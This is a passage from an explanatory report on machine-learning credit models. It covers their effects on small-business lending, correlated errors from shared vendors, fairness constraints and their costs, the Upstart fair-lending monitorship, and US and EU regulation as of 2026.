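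These are possible outcomes, not estimates of what has happened to interest rates. The AI result also applies only to the short run, because the model does not let existing lenders withdraw their money or change their technology when the new ones arrive. The model also assumes that borrowers try lenders in order of price, which real borrowers rarely do. Someone who gives up after one refusal, or never finds the cheaper lender, is worse off than anyone in the model.

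### Banks, AI jobs and small firms

If models favour borrowers who are easy to assess from data, small businesses with little on file should be among the first affected. *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Spiegel and three co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2026) found that banks using AI more intensively tend to have a smaller share of small-business loans, higher returns on assets and a higher share of problem loans. The researchers suggest that AI helps banks process hard information such as credit scores and financial statements, and that banks then make fewer loans that depend on personal relationships.

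*Bank AI use was linked to a smaller share of small-business lending* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study that measured banks' AI use by the AI skills they asked for in online job advertisements. This measure includes hiring for fraud detection as well as underwriting, and misses small banks that buy finished models from vendors. The result is an association, and because smaller banks find AI harder to adopt and tend to lend more to small firms, any comparison has to separate the effect of AI from that of bank size. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer loans. If a bank has $100 million of small-business loans out of $1 billion, its share is 10%. If AI helps it make another $400 million of other loans, the share drops to about 7%, even though the bank still has $100 million of small-business loans.

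The higher share of problem loans does not necessarily mean the credit models are bad. *Screening with Price and Data* fits a theoretical model to a fintech lender and finds that better data can raise the lender's default rate, because serving weaker applicants becomes profitable.

Other evidence points towards more small-business lending. Piao, Wang and Weng, in *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, used confidential Census Bureau surveys, in which the share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used more AI lent significantly more to distant small firms, and fewer of those borrowers defaulted. The effect was stronger in poorer areas and in places with fewer banks. To help isolate the effect of AI, Piao and colleagues used banks' distance from AI vendors, which affects how easily a bank can adopt the technology. They found no similar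 effect for cloud systems or other software.

This is better causal evidence than the San Francisco study, but it concerns an earlier generation of AI and a different outcome. Both results could be true. Hard information can only help a distant bank, which never had a relationship with the firm, but the same change may hurt a local firm whose banker used to vouch for it.

### One vendor, many lenders

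Lenders that buy the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The American vendor Zest AI supplies underwriting models to more than 180 banks and credit unions, according to Quartz. A vendor may fit a separate model for each client, so lenders that share a vendor do not necessarily make the same mistakes. But models trained on similar data will probably have some errors in common.

When lenders use different models, an applicant overpriced by one may get a better offer from another. Suppose a woman has an 8% risk of default, and three lenders estimate it at 5%, 8% and 11%. She takes the lowest interest rate, 10.5%, and the lender that underestimated her risk earns only 1.7% on the loan, less than its cost of funds. If all three used the model that estimates her risk at 11%, she would pay 18% at every lender. A shared model protects lenders from winning the customers they have underpriced,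 but it also removes the main protection for customers it overprices.

Most of the evidence on people whom every institution rejects comes from hiring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The share was much higher when all the firms used the same model.

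Data from real employers are less alarming so far. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, and found 42 models in use at more than one company and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. Applicants scored twice by the same model got the same score both times. But very few people had applied to two employers that shared a model, so the effect was limited. Borrowers who shop around for a loan may be more exposed, since a single car dealer can send one application to several lenders.

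The philosophy paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk that someone will be shut out everywhere. This doubt has some merit in lending because lenders were never independent. Most already relied on the same few credit bureaus and often on the same score, so a lender that replaces the score with its own model may make errors less like its competitors'. Lenders that use the same model can also set different cutoffs, so one may approve an applicant whom another refuses.

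The hiring researchers' test could settle part of this for loans. They compared how often people failed at every firm they applied to with how often that would happen if the firms' decisions were unrelated. If three lenders each refuse half of their applicants, 12.5% of people who apply to all three would be refused by all of them by chance. A higher figure would mean that the refusals overlap. Accurate lenders' refusals should overlap somewhat, because they would all refuse the same people who are going to default. The overlap is harmful when lenders repeatedly refuse people who would have repaid, which researchers could estimate by following refused applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages.

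## What would a different objective have changed?

Lenders train most credit models to predict default, but they could choose other objectives, and each would lead them to approve different people. With the same data, a modeller could predict profit, or look for the most accurate model that keeps two groups' approval rates close together. With the right experiments, a modeller could even try to predict which applicants a loan would help.

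### Six applicants, four targets

Suppose six people each ask for $1,000, and the lender has money for three loans. All the figures here are invented.

| Applicant | Group | Default risk within 12 months | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2% | $20 | $50 |
| Ben | 1 | 4% | $50 | $20 |
| Cal | 1 | 5% | $30 | $40 |
| Dee | 2 | 7% | $60 | $90 |
| Eli | 1 | 9% | $80 | −$60 |
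| Fay | 2 | 12% | $10 | $200 |

Ana will probably repay early, so she would pay little interest. Eli tends to pay late and owes fees, which makes him the most profitable customer and leaves him worse off. Fay would use the money to repair the van she works from. She has the most to gain and is also the most likely to default.

| Target | Approved | Average default risk | Total profit | Total gain to borrowers |
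|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest default risk | Ana, Ben, Cal | 3.7% | $100 | $110 |
| Highest profit | Ben, Dee, Eli | 6.7% | $190 | $50 |
| Lowest default risk, with equal approval rates in both groups | Ana, Ben, Dee | 4.3% | $130 | $160 |
| Greatest gain to borrowers | Ana, Dee, Fay | 7.0% | $90 | $340 |

If the lender selects borrowers for profit instead of low default risk, Dee and Eli replace Ana and Cal. If it still selects for low default risk but limits the gap in approval rates between groups, Dee replaces Cal. If it aims to help borrowers, Dee and Fay replace Ben and Cal. Nobody gets a loan under all four targets. Limiting the approval gap earns the lender $60 less than selecting for profit, but $30 more than selecting for low default risk alone, because the borrowers least likely to default are not always the most profitable.

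Real targets probably overlap more than these, since RappiCard earned nearly the same amount with default and profit models. Upstart already uses something close to a profit target, since its model estimates default and early repayment and combines them into expected cash flows. Repayment records don't contain the values in the last column of the first table, so a lender would need experiments like the Nigerian one to estimate them. Most of the evidence on changing the objective therefore concerns limits on group gaps.

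### Separate cutoffs for lower-income areas

A lender can limit a gap between groups without changing the model by moving the cutoff for one group. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues simulated this in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), using a random sample of US credit bureau files from 2000 to 2021. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, without data on where people lived, to predict who would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments over the next two years, excluding people who were already that far behind. They compared residents of low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the figure for the surrounding area, with everyone else.

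Their simulated lender earns one unit from each borrower who repays and loses four on each who defaults:

simulated profit = approved repayers − 4 × approved defaulters

The lender breaks even on any group in which one borrower in five defaults. When it used XGBoost and the single cutoff that maximised profit, it approved 91% of the applicants who would go on to repay in better-off areas, but only 85% of such applicants in lower-income areas.

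Meursault and colleagues kept the cutoff for better-off areas and lowered the one for poorer areas until the lender approved the same percentage of repayers in both. This cost the XGBoost lender about 0.6% of its simulated profit. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost had raised profit by about 1%, so a lender that made both changes would still earn more than before.

A lower cutoff also admits more people who will default. In lower-income areas, approved defaulters rose from 2.3% to 4.1% of residents, and Meursault and colleagues count these people as losers from the policy. They also report that approved repayers rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of residents. One of these two figures is probably wrong, because closing a gap of six or seven points cannot add nearly ten approved repayers per hundred residents. A rise of about five points would fit the reported loss of profit and would mean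 that roughly a quarter of the extra borrowers defaulted.

The simulation has no interest rates, and it assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts. A later version of *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* still concludes that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cutoffs. The larger obstacle is the law, which generally bars lenders from using an applicant's neighbourhood in a decision because it can stand in for race.

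### What other constraints cost

A lender can also change how it trains the model. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tried this with 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. He measured the gap in approval rates with the disparate-impact ratio, a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. If a lender approves 60% of other applicants, a ratio of 0.67 means it approves about 40% of the group.

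The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, although it used no sensitive characteristics. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Reweighing the training data then raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. In this method, a second model detects group differences in the first model's output, and training penalises the first model for them.

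Reweighing gives each past loan a weight that removes the link between group and default:

weight = (group's share of loans × outcome's share of loans) / share of loans with both

Suppose a lender has 100 past loans. Group 1 took 80 of them and defaulted on 8, and group 2 took 20 and defaulted on 6. Each defaulted loan in group 2 gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.14 / 0.06, or 0.47, and each defaulted loan in group 1 gets a weight of 1.4. The model then trains on the weighted loans, in which both groups have a default rate of 14%.

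The small drop in AUC is therefore only part of the harm. If group 2 actually defaults at 30% and group 1 at 10%, a model trained on the weighted loans will tend to underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other, and a lender that uses those estimates to set prices will misprice loans to both. The audit by Coots and colleagues showed how little an error of this kind can affect AUC. Alcarva's result is good evidence that a lender can narrow an approval gap without badly damaging its ranking of borrowers, but it comes from one lender and provides little evidence about profit.

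Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann measured profit in a 2022 comparison of methods for building fairness into scorecards. They concluded that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) report in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* that the choice of fairness definition in that study made a marked difference to both profit and the number of people included. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann recommended separation, which requires equal error rates across groups, both among people who repay and among people who default. Meursault and colleagues set cutoffs that equalise error rates only among people who repay.

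Fang and colleagues propose another goal, which is to narrow the gap between groups in how much rejected applicants must improve to qualify. One rejected applicant might need another $200 of income, for example, while another needs $400. In mortgage data, they found that rejected women were further from qualifying than rejected men, even when the model met the usual fairness tests. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half with modest changes in predictions. A stricter version, which accounted for how a change in income also changes the debt ratio, cut the gap by over 90% but raised expected losses.

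These studies treat the accuracy of the available models as given. Fang and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fu and others in which a rule requiring equal outcomes weakens firms' incentive to invest in accuracy and can leave everyone worse off, including the group it was meant to protect. Meursault and colleagues hope instead that lenders who adopt better models will use part of the gain to pay for fairer cutoffs. Neither prediction has been tested in a working credit market.

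### The search for a fairer Upstart model

American law puts this idea into practice through the less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Such models often exist because many models can be equally accurate overall but give different predictions for particular people.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders look for them. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams commonly sort variables into red, yellow and green lists, and most thoroughly test the models that affect customers most directly. Other practices varied widely. Interviewees said visits from bank examiners had driven the work more than anything else.

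The most detailed public account is *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart from 2020 to 2024. The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90, which was the case only for Black applicants. It then assumed that predicting default and early repayment served a legitimate business need, and searched for a less discriminatory model that would still meet that need.

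Its team tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. They retrained the model each time and recorded its accuracy and the gaps between groups. They rejected any version that created a significant new gap for another group.

The hard part was deciding how much accuracy an alternative could lose. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loans into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out, then repeating this for each part. The average error is itself uncertain, and the monitor put its standard error at 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale. It proposed to treat any alternative within 10 points of the existing model as good enough. Two candidates stood out:

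| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratio | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 and judged Model 4 too inaccurate. The gains and losses fall on different parties, because Upstart earns a fee on each loan while its partners bear the defaults. The profit figures also assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right, but the monitor found that it overestimated defaults.

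In another test, the monitor trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in error measured during development may not last on later loans. But the team had chosen which variables to drop using data that ran into 2021, which gave the alternative an unfair advantage on the later loans.

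#### Where the company and the monitor disagreed

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended using the method for future versions rather than adopting Model 2. In its last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor says Upstart adopted nearly all its recommendations but refused the 10-point tolerance.

An invented example shows how the monitor and Upstart disagreed. An existing model has errors of 100, 120, 90, 110 and 80 on five parts of the data, which gives an average of 100 and a standard error of about 7. An alternative has errors of 105, 125, 95, 115 and 85. The alternative passes under the monitor's method because its average of 105 is within one standard error of 100. Upstart compares the two models part by part and rejects the alternative because its error is 5 points higher every time.

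Upstart has the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate. The monitor was asking whether the loss of accuracy matters in practice, but its tolerance doesn't suit that question well because it depends on the number of test parts. The monitor calculated that with 15 parts the tolerance would shrink to about 5 points, although each lending mistake would cost as much as before. A limit stated in lost profit would be easier to defend.

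Upstart's stricter rule accepts no loss of accuracy, so the company will rarely adopt a fairer model. This is because developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, and a fairer one will usually score at least slightly worse. The monitor warned that Upstart's testing could become "window-dressing". Some other lenders tolerate a fall of up to 5% in their accuracy measure. Upstart replied that it depends more than a bank does on investors who care about precise predictions. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company also told the press that lower approvals for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of inequality.

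The dispute over educational data ended in more agreement. Upstart stopped grouping universities by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the figures for universities where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, so that on average they count the same as other universities. That change addresses the complaint about Howard graduates more directly than any search for an alternative model would.

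### How far a search can go

For models that add up weighted inputs, a lender can find the best alternative exactly. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun set this up as an optimisation problem that finds the smallest gap between groups while keeping wrong approvals and wrong refusals within set limits. But the solution is exact only for one fixed set of past loans, and the improvement may not carry over to new applicants.

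Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative. They give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly the borrowers who repaid in an old set of loans, and everyone in a newer set of applications. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. A rejected applicant who sues could always find some model that beats the lender's on data both sides have already seen, and the court would have no fresh data to check it on. They argue that a court would therefore also have to ask whether the proposed model is reasonable, for example whether it is much more complicated than the lender's.

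They also prove that a group's size and default rate restrict the combinations of accuracy and equality any model can reach, and that finding a fairer model of equal value cannot, in general, be done efficiently. The second limit matters less in practice, because when they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, in some cases at no cost to the lender.

Lenders have complained that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever, since another attempt might always find a fairer one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that civil rights law already requires a reasonable search, but cautions that some algorithms are too flawed to use even in their fairest version.

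All these methods keep the lender's target. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set aside whether a plaintiff might challenge the target or the data. In the example of six applicants, a search of this kind could replace Cal with Dee but would never select Fay.

### American law in December 2026

The legal pressure to search comes from the disparate impact doctrine, and federal support for that doctrine has weakened. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21.

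The CFPB now says the Act does not cover unintentional effects, but that does not settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read it as prohibiting disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the new reading. Opponents have already sued.

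The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. Meursault and colleagues had suggested these programmes as a legal route to separate cutoffs, and Upstart had proposed one with lower rates in certain neighbourhoods. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who is eligible. A programme defined by neighbourhood income might still qualify, but a lender would be taking a risk.

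Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015. The CFPB acknowledges that its rule leaves that Act and state laws unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The rule therefore weakens fair lending law most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, where lenders use much of their machine learning. Even for these loans, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

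In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Using that rate raises the same objection as Upstart's use of universities, because the lender judges applicants partly by how others from their college repaid.

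### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of the CFPB's rule rely mainly on the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. They say this phrase refers to a lender's reasons, not the results of its decisions. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) explains the bureau's further argument that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate impact under every anti-discrimination law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) criticises earlier enforcement for relying on broad theories without proof that the lender had caused the harm.

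The objection about cause has some merit, because most of a racial gap in denials can come from financial differences that the lender did not create. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State in 2022 and estimated that about 77% of a 7.9-point racial gap in denials worked through financial factors such as debt relative to income. He treats the other 23% as a minimum for direct discrimination. That is too confident, because Bhutta and colleagues found evidence that lenders see relevant facts missing from researchers' data.

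Opponents of the rule answer that the regulation had contained an "effects test" since 1977, based on the Act's legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) cites 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Opponents also argue that an algorithm has no intentions, and that a lender that leaves race out of its model will rarely have discriminated on purpose. Without disparate impact, they say, nobody could challenge a model that refuses creditworthy people in one group when an equally good model would have approved them.

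Past court decisions mostly favour the opponents, though a higher court could still adopt the CFPB's reading. Whether the doctrine is good policy depends largely on how often a lender can close a gap without losing much accuracy. If most gaps reflect real differences in risk, the doctrine mainly adds compliance costs and pushes lenders towards loans that will default. If fairer models of nearly equal accuracy are common, it gives lenders a reason to look for them that they would otherwise lack. Upstart's search for fairer models supports the second view, but only for a modest improvement, since Model 2 lost little accuracy and Model 4 lost more.

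### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates credit assessment software before anyone has complained about a decision. It classifies software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not companies, as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Developers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system.

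The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027 at the latest. EU data protection law, which already applies to banks, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

The Act does not require equal approval rates or tell lenders what to predict. It allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, whereas American lenders still have to infer race for loans other than mortgages.
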